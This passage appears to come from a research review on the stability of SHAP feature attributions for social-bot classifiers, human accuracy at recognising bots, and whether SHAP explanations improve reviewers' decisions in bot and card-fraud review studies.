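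Real models were much less lopsided. When Caraker and colleagues counted splits in models trained on simulated data with the same correlation, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. At $r = 0.3$, the formula predicts a ratio of only 1.1, but the deepest trees had a ratio of 2.2, so something other than correlation also affected the ratio. The formula is at best a rough guide to the direction of the effect.

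A random forest trains its trees independently, so a feature used in one tree gains no advantage in later ones. Caraker and colleagues argue that two equally useful features should therefore get nearly equal credit, with a ratio that differs from 1 by order $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of trees. For BotometerLite's 100 trees, that would be very roughly 10%. They didn't test this. Even if they are right, the lengths of the bars would be more stable than their order, since a tiny change can reverse two bars of almost the same length. But a change from 0.11 and 0.10 to 0.10 and 0.11 would mislead a reviewer much less than a bar that vanishes.

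### How often do rankings change?

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets, mostly from a standard benchmark collection. For each dataset, they trained 20 gradient-boosted models that differed only in the random seed, then examined every pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5. They called a pair unstable if more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20) ranked the two features' importance in the opposite order from the majority. They counted a dataset as unstable if it had at least one such pair. Of the 77 datasets, 52 were unstable (68%, with a 95% confidence interval of 56–77%).

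At least one pair was unstable in 35% of datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% of those with 20 to 99. The datasets with more features also had far more pairs that could be unstable, which made this criterion easier to meet. BotometerLite has 20 features, at the bottom of the second range.

The survey also had little statistical power. If 10% of possible training runs would reverse a pair, the chance of seeing at least three reversals in 20 runs is only 32%. (The paper elsewhere gives the power as about 60%, but its table shows that this figure is for a true rate of 15%.) Caraker and colleagues infer that 68% is an underestimate, but chance can also inflate the figure. A pair with a true rate of 5%, which shouldn't count, still has a 7.5% chance of showing at least three reversals. If a dataset had ten such pairs and they were independent, there would be a 54% chance that at least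 one made the dataset look unstable. It is therefore hard to say whether 68% is too low or too high.

In a bot classifier, the main concern is unstable rankings of features that are both correlated with each other and about equally useful to the model, since correlation alone doesn't make a ranking unstable. In a dataset on breast tumours, two measures of size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons, while another pair with a correlation of 0.82 did so in only 2%, because one feature clearly mattered more. In data from Lending Club, a loan site, no pair of correlated features was unstable, even though a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86.

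Fixing the random seed doesn't keep explanations stable when the training data changes. Boosting software that uses all the accounts and features for every tree produces the same model from the same data, whatever the seed. But when Caraker and colleagues removed the randomness from training and trained 50 models, each on a different 80% of the rows in the tumour data, 45 of the 435 pairs of features were still unstable, compared with 67 when the randomness came from the software. A platform also changes the training data when it retrains its classifier on newly labelled accounts.

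The paper is a preprint by three independent researchers, and its parts deserve different levels of trust. The team checked 305 theorems with Lean, software that verifies every step of a proof, so it matters little for the proofs' validity that AI agents wrote most of them. The central theorem assumes only that good models disagree. The ratio of $1/(1-r^2)$ depends on the assumed split counts, and Lean can confirm the algebra but not that boosting software behaves as assumed. The argument about random forests is informal, and the survey is a measurement that anyone with the code can repeat.

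*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) reports the same effect, but it appears to be a companion paper, so it isn't independent confirmation. It also cites research from 2019 and 2020 showing that a feature's importance can vary widely among nearly optimal models.

Better independent evidence comes from *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), which examined models that predict how goods travel. It compared global SHAP rankings of 47 features across 190 pairs of training runs, using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. A linear model averaged 0.92, and the tree ensembles averaged 0.76 to 0.79. Random forests were only slightly more stable than gradient-boosted trees.

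Much of the disagreement came from features of little importance swapping places near the bottom of the list. The study concludes that researchers can report the top features of tree ensembles with more confidence than those of a single neural network. But the top features differed substantially between models of different types, even though their accuracies were less than four percentage points apart. An older paper, *The best way to select features?* (2020), also notes that retraining a random forest on different portions of a dataset changes its SHAP rankings, even with a SHAP method designed for trees.

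### What changes for one account

A stable global ranking of features doesn't guarantee that the chart a reviewer sees for one account is stable. For example, a model might attribute 0.20 to followers count and 0.10 to list memberships for 500 of 1,000 accounts, and the reverse for the other 500. If the two halves swap attributions after retraining, both features still average 0.15 and the global ranking stays the same, even though the top feature changes for every account.

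Caraker and colleagues argue that individual explanations are, on average, at least as unstable as the global ranking, because averaging over many cases smooths out some of the variation. This seems right as a tendency, but they assume that averaging doesn't change the gap in importance between two features. For an account with fifteen digits in its screen name, the digit count may have a SHAP value so much larger than the others that it would rank first after any retraining.

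They also simulated 10,000 loan applications with eight features, five of which were correlated types of income, and trained 25 models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason for rejection depended on which model provided the explanation. The team deliberately built this overlap between features into the data, so the percentage is an example of what can happen and not an estimate of the typical rate.

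Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how individual explanations changed on four real datasets about income, credit and diabetes. In five runs, they varied the random seed for training and kept the explanation settings fixed. In another five, they kept the model fixed and varied the background sample. Retraining generally changed the explanations more on the two small datasets (392 and 988 cases), while varying the background sample generally changed them more on the two large ones (about 45,000 cases each). BotometerLite's training set, with roughly 18,600 accounts, is between these sizes.

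Explanations varied considerably even for confident predictions (scores above 0.9 or below 0.1). They generally varied more for borderline cases (scores between 0.4 and 0.6), but on one of the large datasets the explanations for confident predictions were sometimes less stable than those for borderline cases.

### Background data and sampling error

On the same credit dataset, Hwang and colleagues explained a neural network using random background samples of 100 people. The top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs for the same model and person. The choice of background sample is the most likely cause. KernelSHAP's sampling of feature sets probably contributed little, because the dataset has only ten features and the software's limit of 1,024 sets was enough to cover every combination.

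The SHAP values changed only slightly, but this was enough to reorder the features because several had values of similar size. A bar chart of the values would therefore have been less misleading than a list of "top reasons". On the two small datasets, the top feature stayed first in 96–97% of runs.

K-means is a common way to make a background sample of typical cases. It sorts the data into clusters and uses the centre of each one. This greatly reduced the variation between runs, but the explanations often differed from those based on the full training data. With k-means samples, the top three features for a decision tree trained on the credit data differed from the full-data explanation by more than a reference level in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random samples.

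For most bot classifiers, the practical remedy is to use interventional TreeSHAP with a large, fixed background sample, which gives the same chart every time it runs on the same account. But this only makes the result repeatable, and someone still has to choose which accounts go in the sample.

That decision can change the direction of a bar. Suppose each digit in an account's screen name adds 0.04 to its bot score, regardless of its other features, and an account has five digits. Ordinary accounts average one digit and previously flagged accounts average six. The marginal SHAP value is

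$$0.04 \times (5 - 1) = +0.16$$

against a background of ordinary accounts, and

$$0.04 \times (5 - 6) = -0.04$$

against a background of flagged ones. The first chart suggests that the digits make the account look like a bot, and the second that they make it look human. Both are correct comparisons, so a reviewer needs to know what the account is being compared with.

Retraining can change an explanation more than the choice of background data does. Caraker and colleagues explained one neural network for the tumour data 20 times, each time with a different background sample of 50 cases, and the order of 11% of feature pairs was unstable. With samples of 200 cases, this fell to 4%. Retraining the network made 87% of pairs unstable. The tumour dataset has only 569 cases, so this result fits Hwang and colleagues' finding that retraining matters more when data is scarce.

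### Bins and codes

Developers often simplify a feature before training, for example by sorting account ages into "under a month", "one to twelve months" and "over a year". *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, FAccT 2025) tested such choices on US census data. The researchers trained gradient-boosted trees to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then sorted age into bins and retrained the model. For some people, age moved by as many as 20 places in the SHAP ranking. Where age had been the top feature, it often fell by three to five places.

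Part of this change is legitimate. A model given only a person's age band has less information, so a smaller attribution may describe that model correctly. Some of the change could also come from retraining, because each set of bins required a new model.

A second experiment avoids both problems. Hwang and colleagues kept the original model and changed only the data given to the explanation software. They searched for bin boundaries that would make age look unimportant, and lowered its average importance rank. The altered explanations still matched the model's original yes/no prediction in at least 88% of cases. For a model that predicts public health insurance coverage, merging the "White" and "Black" categories brought the apparent importance of race close to zero. A company could hide a classifier's reliance on a sensitive feature in the same way, and an auditor who received only the processed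 data would have trouble noticing.

If a bot classifier uses decision trees, taking the logarithm of follower counts should barely change its marginal SHAP values, because the accounts stay in the same order and the trees can separate them in the same way. Binning the counts can change the values more because it discards information.

The coding of yes/no features can also change the attributions if the software fills in unknown features from a single reference case. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the reference case has a zero for every feature. A man's gender gets an attribution of 0 if the data codes men as 0, and −10 if it codes them as 1, although the two models make identical predictions. A bot classifier's verified flag would have the same problem. In Chen and colleagues' linear example, the coding makes no difference if the reference is the average of the data.

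### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues address this by training many models with different seeds, calculating each feature's average absolute SHAP value in every model, and averaging the results. In simulated data, rankings from a single model reversed 16–19% of the pairs of correlated features, compared with 3–4% for averages over 25 models. Recalculating SHAP on resampled data for the same model didn't help, because the disagreement is between models. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* reports that training one larger boosted model doesn't help either and can make the problem worse.

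The number of models needed depends on how close two features are. If their average attributions differ by $\Delta$ and this difference varies between training runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, then getting the order right 95% of the time takes about

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models, where 2.71 is the square of 1.645, the matching cut-off on a normal distribution. For the closest pair in the tumour data, $\Delta/\sigma$ was about 0.15, which gives 120 models. With 25 models, the order of that pair still reversed 29.8% of the time. The paper reports no reversals with 50 models, but the team had only trained 50, so every "sample" of 50 was probably the same set.

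When the order of features remains uncertain, it is sensible to report a tie, which makes the ranking less complete but more stable. A researcher who saw a tie between friends count and friends growth rate would know that the data can't establish which matters more, and a reviewer loses little if both features reflect the same behaviour.

The more serious problem is that the average no longer describes the model that flagged the account. Suppose the platform has deployed the model that outputs $x_1$ rather than the one that outputs $x_2$. The table also includes an unusual account that is very new, so it has a high friends growth rate but an average friends count. The values are signed SHAP values, since averages of absolute values can't add up to an account's score.

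| Model | Both features at 2 | Growth rate 2, count 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed model, $f = x_1$ | values (2, 0), output 2 | values (2, 0), output 2 |
| Retrained model, $f = x_2$ | values (0, 2), output 2 | values (0, 0), output 0 |
| Average | values (1, 1), output 2 | values (1, 0), output 1 |

For the first account, the averaged chart includes a bar for friends count, which the deployed model ignores. For the second, the bars add up to 1, although the deployed model's output is 2. Additivity fails because the chart explains an average of two models, while the reviewer sees the output of only one.

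A platform could avoid this by also using the mean of 25 models' scores as the bot score. The Shapley values of an average are the averages of the Shapley values, so with the same background data the chart would match the score exactly. Running 25 models takes more computation than running one, but with twenty profile features this may be manageable. Alternatively, the platform could keep the deployed model's own chart and mark any bars that changed substantially in retrained versions. Hwang and colleagues similarly recommend reporting how explanations vary over repeated runs instead of presenting one run as the explanation.

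How much this instability matters depends on who uses the explanation. A reviewer who wants to know why the deployed model flagged an account can use that model's SHAP values, which stay the same until someone retrains it. Instability matters more when an account holder appeals after an update and gets a different reason, or when a researcher treats one model's summary plot as a finding about bots.

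### A test for bot classifiers

None of these studies tested a bot classifier, so we can't tell from them how often a flagged account's chart would change. Bot classifiers have several risk factors for instability, including counts and rates that largely duplicate one another. Bots are also usually a minority, and in one of Caraker and colleagues' simulations the number of unstable pairs rose from 7 out of 20 with balanced classes to all 20 when one class was five times as common as the other.

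A direct test would take fairly little compute. A researcher could train 50 random forests on BotometerLite's public training data, varying only the seed, and another 50 on random resamples of the accounts. They would keep only models with nearly the same AUC on accounts from datasets outside the training data, then explain the same few thousand flagged accounts with every model, using interventional TreeSHAP and one fixed set of background accounts.

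The researcher should mainly report the share of accounts whose top feature changes between two models, and how often a large SHAP value shrinks to almost zero or changes sign. Accounts whose scores cross the threshold after retraining should be counted separately, because the decision has changed as well as the explanation. If an account's top feature changes in an estimated 10% of runs, the standard error is about four percentage points with 50 models and nearly seven with 20.

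Repeating the test with gradient-boosted trees would show whether random forests are more stable for this task. Repeating it with different background accounts would show whether the model or the choice of those accounts matters more. The researcher should also group related features, because a reviewer's decision may not change if the explanation switches from friends count to friends growth rate, but a switch from following behaviour to the screen name could lead the reviewer to look for different evidence.

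## How well do people recognise bots, alone and with a score?

Without help, people recognise bots only moderately well, and in most studies they mistake bots for humans more often than humans for bots. Showing them a bot score appears to improve their judgements. But the main experiments on this used other classifiers to decide which answers were correct, which favours any aid based on a classifier.

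### Sensitivity and threshold

A reviewer may miss bots because she cannot tell them from humans, or because she notices a difference but hesitates to accuse anyone. Signal detection theory, a way of analysing decisions based on uncertain evidence, separates these two problems. It assumes that every account seems bot-like to some degree, that bots seem more so on average, and that the reviewer answers "bot" when this impression exceeds a threshold.

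Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the average impressions that bots and humans give, in standard deviations. The response threshold, $c$, is zero if it lies midway between the two averages and positive if the person needs stronger evidence than that to answer "bot". Two rates are enough to calculate both. $H$ is the share of bots that the person calls bots, and $F$ is the share of humans that the person calls bots:

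$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal distribution, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84) \approx 1$.

Kats and Sharif (2022), in *I Have No Idea What a Social Bot Is*, showed 297 people screenshots of 20 Twitter accounts, half of them bots. Each screenshot contained the profile and usually a couple of recent tweets. The average error was 31.7%, and nobody classified all 20 accounts correctly. Participants took 40.13% of the bots for non-bots and 23.27% of the non-bots for bots, so $H$ is about 0.60 and $F$ about 0.23:

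$$d' = 0.25 - (-0.73) = 0.98, \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(0.25 - 0.73) = 0.24$$

Guessing gives a $d'$ of 0, while a person with a $d'$ of 3 and no bias towards either answer would be right 93% of the time. These participants had some ability to tell bots from humans and leaned towards answering "human".

Kats and Sharif repeated the study with 139 volunteers from the software company where Kats worked. The volunteers' average error was almost the same as that of the earlier participants, but they missed fewer bots (33.96%) and mistook more non-bots for bots (31.29%). That gives a $d'$ of 0.90 and a $c$ of 0.04, so they were no better at telling the accounts apart but were more willing to label an account a bot.

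### What people miss

In *Duped by Bots* (2022), Kenny and colleagues asked members of the public to judge 50 Twitter personas and found the same pattern of modest sensitivity and a tendency to answer "human". They conclude in the abstract that people were more averse to mistaking bots for humans than humans for bots. That seems the wrong way round, since someone who leans towards "human" mistakes more bots for humans and fewer humans for bots.

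Participants were also better at telling bots from humans among accounts whose politics they opposed. In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) treat this kind of "myside bias" as a third factor in judgements about misinformation, alongside sensitivity and the general threshold. If someone already leans towards answering "human", lower sensitivity to accounts on their own side means they mistake more of those bots for humans.

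Neither social media experience nor a definition of bots helped people much. In Kenny and colleagues' exploratory analyses, people who reported less social media experience had greater sensitivity, as did people with stronger analytical reasoning. In Kats and Sharif's study, heavy Twitter users did no better than others, but heavy Reddit users did better. After participants were given a short definition of bots halfway through, their odds of a correct answer rose for political bots but fell slightly for every other type of account.

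Fake followers were the hardest type to recognise. In Kats and Sharif's statistical model, the reference participant has a 76% chance of classifying an organisation's account correctly, but the figures imply a 37% chance for a fake follower. The study included only two accounts of each type, so the low figure may reflect those two accounts more than fake followers in general.

People also rely on different evidence than classifiers do. In *The Perception of Social Bots by Human and Machine* (Appling and Briscoe, 2017), 209 crowd workers judged accounts drawn from 39 humans and 39 bots built for an online persuasion contest. The workers answered "bot" only 22% of the time and were 51% accurate, while a classifier was 73% accurate. In a larger set of about 9,600 ratings, a model of the workers' judgements gave tweet content 64% of the weight and the profile description 21%. Follower, friend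 and tweet counts together got 3%, although all three were among the classifier's top four features.

This matters for SHAP because BotometerLite doesn't use tweet text. A chart of its features would show reviewers evidence they might otherwise ignore, though they might not find it convincing.

### Who the humans are

The most reliable bot labels come from researchers who bought the bots themselves. For *Experimental Evaluation* (2024), Kolomeets, Tushkanova and colleagues set up fake groups on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network, paid three traders for "likes", and recorded which accounts delivered them. Sixty-two students who had attended lectures on bot detection then tried to tell these accounts from ordinary ones. They could answer "I do not know", and the researchers excluded those answers from the analysis.

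The students caught about two-thirds of the purchased accounts. They recognised 84% of the cheapest ones, which software had created with minimal profiles, but only 41% of the "high quality" ones, which traders had stolen or bought from real users. They caught 56% of another group, presumably owned by people who perform tasks for money. Kolomeets and colleagues count all of these as bots. But accounts that people run by hand aren't social bots, so labelling a paid person's account "human" isn't really a mistake.

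The results also depended heavily on which ordinary accounts the annotators saw. They mistook only 7.5% of accounts belonging to verified university students for bots, but labelled 61% of a random sample of VKontakte accounts as bots. Many accounts in the random sample were empty or inactive, and some may have been bots, so part of that 61% could be correct.

The table shows how much sensitivity and threshold vary between these studies. The last two columns are rough because they come from group averages rather than individual answers. The rates for Appling and Briscoe follow from their two published percentages if participants saw equal numbers of bots and humans.

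| Participants and accounts | Bots called bots | Humans called bots | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appling and Briscoe, crowd workers | 23% | 21% | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| Kats and Sharif, crowd workers | 60% | 23% | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| Kats and Sharif, software company staff | 66% | 31% | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Kolomeets and colleagues, random accounts | 66% | 61% | 0.12 | −0.34 |
| Kolomeets and colleagues, university students' accounts | 70% | 8% | 1.96 | 0.46 |

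How accurately people recognise bots depends on the genuine profiles they have to tell them apart from. They do fairly well when those profiles are full and active, but barely beat chance when they are neglected. This is a problem for reviewers, because neglected profiles are also the ones that classifiers tend to flag by mistake.

### When reluctance is right

A high threshold isn't necessarily an error. If a share $p$ of the accounts are bots, the threshold that minimises the expected cost of acting against humans ($C_{\text{wrong}}$ each) and missing bots ($C_{\text{miss}}$ each) is

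$$c^* = \frac{1}{d'} \ln \frac{(1-p)\,C_{\text{wrong}}}{p\,C_{\text{miss}}}$$

Suppose half the accounts in a queue are bots and, as before, suspending a real person is four times as bad as leaving a bot active. For a reviewer with a $d'$ of 0.98, the best threshold is $\ln 4 / 0.98 = 1.41$, far stricter than the 0.24 that Kats and Sharif's participants used. At their threshold, about 72% of the accounts they called bots would be bots, which is below the 80% confidence needed to justify a suspension.

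At the stricter threshold, the reviewer would wrongly suspend 3% of the humans but catch only 18% of the bots. Reviewers with weak sensitivity who want to avoid suspending humans have to miss most bots. An aid that only makes them more suspicious doesn't solve this, because it moves their threshold without helping them tell bots from humans.

### Adding a score

*Improving Social Bot Detection Through Aid And Training* (Kenny and colleagues, 2023) describes two experiments that tested whether a score helps. In both, members of the public judged whether each of 60 Twitter personas was a human or a bot in a simulated social media environment. Each experiment had a control group and a group that saw a bot indicator score for each tweet. A third group received a warning about social bots in the first experiment and watched a training video on rules of thumb for spotting bots in the second.

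The score improved performance and reduced overconfidence in both experiments. (People who are 90% sure of their answers on average but get only 70% right are overconfident.) The video also helped, but somewhat less, and the warning had no effect. The result for the warning fits Kats and Sharif's result for their definition, since people can't learn from either one which accounts to suspect. Participants were rarely willing to share content from a persona they had labelled a bot, even if they agreed with the content.

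These results are encouraging, but Kenny and colleagues had no independent record of who ran each account. They estimated the probability that each persona was a bot from the agreement among three machine learning algorithms, so a participant who follows a classifier's score will tend to look accurate even where the classifiers are wrong.

An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose the classifiers' labels are right for 80% of accounts, and a participant is right for 65%, with mistakes unrelated to those of the classifiers. The participant's answers match the labels when both are right or both are wrong:

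$$0.65 \times 0.80 + 0.35 \times 0.20 = 0.59$$

If the participant now copies a score that always agrees with the labels, measured accuracy rises from 59% to 100%, but real accuracy rises only from 65% to 80%. If a more skilled participant with a real accuracy of 85% does the same, measured accuracy rises from 71% to 100%, while real accuracy falls to 80%.

Most people in the studies above are more like the first participant, so a good classifier's score would probably help them, though less than the measurements suggest. The score would help much less on accounts like those in the Italian retweet dataset, where BotometerLite's AUC was 0.60. Checking whether several classifiers agree wouldn't solve this, since they may make the same errors.

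The video's benefit is less suspect because participants who watched it didn't see a classifier's output. But the researchers still measured that benefit against classifier-based labels, and the video's rules may resemble the criteria classifiers use. The finding that the score beat the video is the least secure result, because the labels favour the score most.

Other researchers have added human judgement to the labels. *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* used 20 profiles in each of two experiments. The profiles had either extreme Botometer scores (below 0.1 or above 4.9 out of 5) or ambiguous scores near 2.5, and two of the researchers also coded how bot-like the profiles were. This catches some of the classifier's mistakes, but the VKontakte results suggest that human coders also make many.

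A score also doesn't explain a classification, because it doesn't identify the features responsible. Kenny and colleagues' experiments support showing people scores, but testing whether SHAP adds anything would require a comparison with a group that sees only the score.

### Bots that adapt

Most of these experiments used older bots, but newer ones can hold a conversation. Wampler (2024) reports in *AI among us* that people who discussed politics with language-model bots on a private social network at the University of Notre Dame struggled to identify them as bots afterwards.

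*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) studied bots that adapt through reinforcement learning. The bots learned from rewards for gaining followers and shifting opinions on four political topics, and from penalties when an automated detector suspended them. They operated for five days on an experimental platform with 80 bot accounts and 225 accounts belonging to people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Only 86 of those people took an active part, and only 32 took part every day.

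Each day, participants reported accounts they suspected of being bots. Nobody told them whether they were right, and they didn't improve over the five days. Of the accounts with a single report, 47% were bots, compared with 86% of the seven accounts with four reports. Nobody reported 228 of the accounts, including 38 of the bots.

La Gatta and colleagues then compared these reports with several detectors and with combinations of the two. In the table, precision is the share of flagged accounts that are bots, and recall is the share of bots that the method flags.

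| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's reports, weighted by each person's record | 0.672 | 0.513 | 0.582 | 0.645 |
| BotBuster, trained on TwiBot-20 | 0.564 | 0.600 | 0.582 | 0.558 |
| Random forest that called every account a bot | 0.513 | 1.000 | 0.678 | 0.513 |
| Llama 70B, after further training on this platform's accounts | 0.709 | 0.793 | 0.749 | 0.684 |
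| Detectors only, weighted average | 0.831 | 0.675 | 0.745 | 0.777 |
| Detectors and people, weighted average | 0.871 | 0.675 | 0.761 | 0.795 |
| Detectors and people, "meta voting" | 0.741 | 0.746 | 0.801 | 0.761 |

The paper concludes that combining people and AI works best, but the evidence for this is weak. The F1 of 0.801 for meta voting can't be right, because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and so can't exceed their ordinary average, which is 0.744 here. This is true even if the figures are averages over several test rounds. Without the meta voting result, the strongest evidence for including people is the weighted average, where they raise accuracy from 0.777 to 0.795.

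That gain amounts to about three accounts, because the test seems to have been smaller than the paper states. People correctly reported 41 bots, missed 39 and wrongly reported 20 humans, which makes 59 errors. On the stated 305 accounts, their accuracy would be 0.81. The published accuracy of 0.645 fits 166 accounts, the 80 bots plus the 86 active participants. The detectors' figures fit 156 accounts, so people and detectors may not have been tested on the same accounts.

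Another problem is that La Gatta and colleagues weighted each person's reports by that person's F1 score over the whole experiment, which depends on whether those same reports were correct. They defend this as a stand-in for a platform that audits its users, but such a platform would have to weight new reports by users' past performance.

Surprisingly, the 72 participants with a master's degree or higher had an F1 of 0.068, compared with 0.542 for the other 14. La Gatta and colleagues suggest that highly educated people looked for stereotypical signs that the bots no longer showed, but they didn't test this. Kats and Sharif, by contrast, found that people with at least an associate's degree did better.

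The figures are also inconsistent if they are averages over individuals. The two education groups imply an overall average of 0.145, while the split between men and women implies 0.449 for the same 86 people. Swapping the education labels would give 0.465, so a labelling error could explain the mismatch. Alternatively, the team may have calculated F1 from each group's pooled reports, in which case a few active reporters could account for most of the difference. A surprising 84% of the crowd workers reported holding a master's degree, and some may have misstated their education.

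Even if the combined method works, that doesn't show that reviewers benefit from seeing a score, because the participants never saw the detectors' output. A formula combined their judgements with the detectors' afterwards.

### Trained reviewers

Practice and motivation can make a large difference. In *Social Turing Tests*, Wang, Mohanlal and colleagues (2012) asked several groups to judge fake and genuine profiles from Facebook and Renren, a Chinese social network. Experienced, motivated "experts" and a group of American undergraduates had nearly perfect results. Crowd workers missed more fakes but, like the experts, almost never accused a real user. People spent less time on each profile as they went on, and the crowd workers then made more mistakes while the experts stayed accurate.

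These profiles were probably easier to judge than the accounts in later studies. Genuine Renren users had 302 photos on average, while the fakes had 22. The researchers also verified the fakes manually, so they may have excluded any that looked entirely genuine to them. Many fake accounts are run by people, so recognising them isn't quite the same task as recognising bots.

None of these studies tested platforms' own reviewers, who have more to go on than a public profile. For example, Wang and colleagues describe a method, which worked well on Renren, of looking for accounts that send many friend requests and have them rejected. Platforms can see these rejections, which outsiders normally can't, and they also hold login records, but it isn't clear how much of this reaches individual reviewers. Reviewers may also learn from appeals, whereas La Gatta and colleagues' participants got no feedback.

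On the other hand, professional reviewers may face harder cases. Researchers often choose clear examples, while a platform can handle the most obvious bots automatically and leave its staff the doubtful ones. The results for lay participants could therefore underestimate or overestimate how well professional reviewers do. An experiment with professional reviewers should give them their usual records, because a chart of public profile features may add little for someone who can already see that most people reject an account's friend requests.

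## Do SHAP explanations improve reviewers' decisions on flagged cases?

No experiment seems to have tested SHAP with people who review bot flags. In the closest tasks studied, mainly the review of possible card fraud, SHAP explanations haven't reliably made people more accurate, though several versions of SHAP have made them more confident in their decisions.

Research on bots has not tested whether SHAP explanations improve reviewers' decisions. Shevtsov and colleagues found that the SHAP plot for their US election model matched their own expectations. *Bot Detective* describes a public service that scores Twitter accounts with a random forest, explains each score feature by feature and collects feedback from users. That feedback can show whether users agree with an explanation, but not whether it improves their decisions. Han, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Distilling Multi-Dimensional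 Clues for Interpretable Social Bot Detection*, trained a system to write readable clues about an account. The clues helped large language models detect bots, but that doesn't show they would help a person. *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* calls explainability essential for trustworthy detection and asks for research on how it interacts with model performance, which is a separate question from how it affects reviewers.

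### Fraud review as a substitute

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes how a large online retailer checks its card payments. A random forest gives each payment a score from 0 to 1,000. The system approves payments that score below 500 (82.1% of them) and rejects those above 617 (3.2%). Analysts review those in between and can approve them, reject them or pass them to a senior colleague.

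This is much like reviewing bot flags. A tree model scores each case using a table of features. People review the cases the model is unsure about and decide whether to act, dismiss the flag or look for more evidence.

One difference is that fraud is easier to study, because the owner of a stolen card usually disputes the charge and the retailer eventually learns about much of the fraud that its analysts missed, whereas nobody may ever learn who ran a suspicious account. The reviewers also use different evidence. A fraud analyst looks at addresses, purchase history and device location, which is the kind of data that the model uses. A bot reviewer can read an account's posts, which BotometerLite ignores, so a SHAP chart of profile features would cover less of what the reviewer considers.

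### Does the chart add anything to the score?

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) compared a score alone with a score plus a SHAP chart. The 159 participants, mostly students, looked at cases that a classifier had labelled positive and decided whether the label was right.

In Weerts and colleagues' first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged ten people whom a random forest with five features had classified as earning more than $50,000 a year. They saw each person twice, first with the model's score alone and then with a SHAP chart added. They were right 59% of the time before seeing the chart and 61% afterwards. An equivalence test ruled out a gain or loss in accuracy of more than five percentage points.

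Many more answers changed than these averages suggest. The published test statistic implies that, of 978 pairs of answers, about 74 went from wrong to right after the chart appeared and about 62 went from right to wrong. That is about one answer in seven, though some students might have changed their minds on a second look even without a chart.

The equivalence result is weaker than it looks. The test treats the 978 pairs as independent, but they come from about 100 students judging the same ten cases. People may also be reluctant to change an answer they have just given, which would hide some of SHAP's effect.

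The second experiment avoided that last problem by showing all the information at once. The 57 participants, mostly graduate and PhD students, judged predictions about pupils' maths results at two Portuguese schools, based on thirteen features. Each participant saw SHAP charts for half the cases. SHAP again had no significant effect on accuracy, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large gain or a large loss.

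The participants' written reasons show that they did use the charts. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 people who had a chart mentioned the number of absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who had none. Weerts and colleagues conclude that large SHAP values can draw attention to features that people would otherwise overlook. That would help bot reviewers only if those features were real signs of automation.

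Professional analysts took part in the next two studies, both set at the same retailer. For *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues recruited three analysts and gave them payments from the uncertain middle range. The analysts first reviewed 200 payments with the transaction data alone, then 200 with the model's score as well, and then 300 with each of three kinds of explanation: SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter, another method for tree models. Each explanation listed six features, in red if they raised the score and in green if they lowered it.

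The table puts their results beside those of Amarasinghe and colleagues, who repeated the experiment with a different design.

| What analysts saw | 2021: accuracy | 2021: seconds per case | 2022: accuracy | 2022: seconds per case | 2022: revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
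| data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| data, score and random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| data, score and irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In 2021 the analysts were slowest and most accurate with data alone. Adding the score made them 15 seconds faster but cut their accuracy by 11 points, a drop that Jesus and colleagues found statistically significant at their 10% threshold. When SHAP explanations were added too, accuracy was 8.7 points higher than with just the data and score.

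That gain is the best result for SHAP in any of these studies. It narrowly missed statistical significance after the team corrected for multiple comparisons. Treating the reviews as independent gives a 95% interval from about zero to 18 points. The sensitivity measure $d'$, calculated from the published rates of caught fraud and false alarms, is also highest with SHAP, at 0.68, compared with 0.64 with data alone and 0.18 with the score. By this measure, the analysts told fraud from legitimate payments as well with SHAP as with data alone, and they took 14 seconds less.

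There are two reasons to be cautious about SHAP's gain. Half of the payments in this experiment were fraudulent, so the 51% accuracy with the score alone is about what random guessing would achieve, and the gain is measured against that unusually poor result. The analysts also went through the stages in a fixed order. They had practised on 400 payments before they saw explanations, which may account for part of the improvement.

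Other positive results have different limitations. Amarasinghe and colleagues discuss a 2018 experiment by Scott Lundberg and others, in which five anaesthetists looked for signs that a patient's blood oxygen would fall during surgery. They did clearly better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than with their own expertise alone. Nobody saw the predictions without the explanations, so the predictions may have produced the whole benefit. Weerts and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which SHAP explanations made people better at predicting a model's output. This suggests that people can learn from SHAP how a model behaves, but a reviewer also has to judge whether the model is right about the case at hand.

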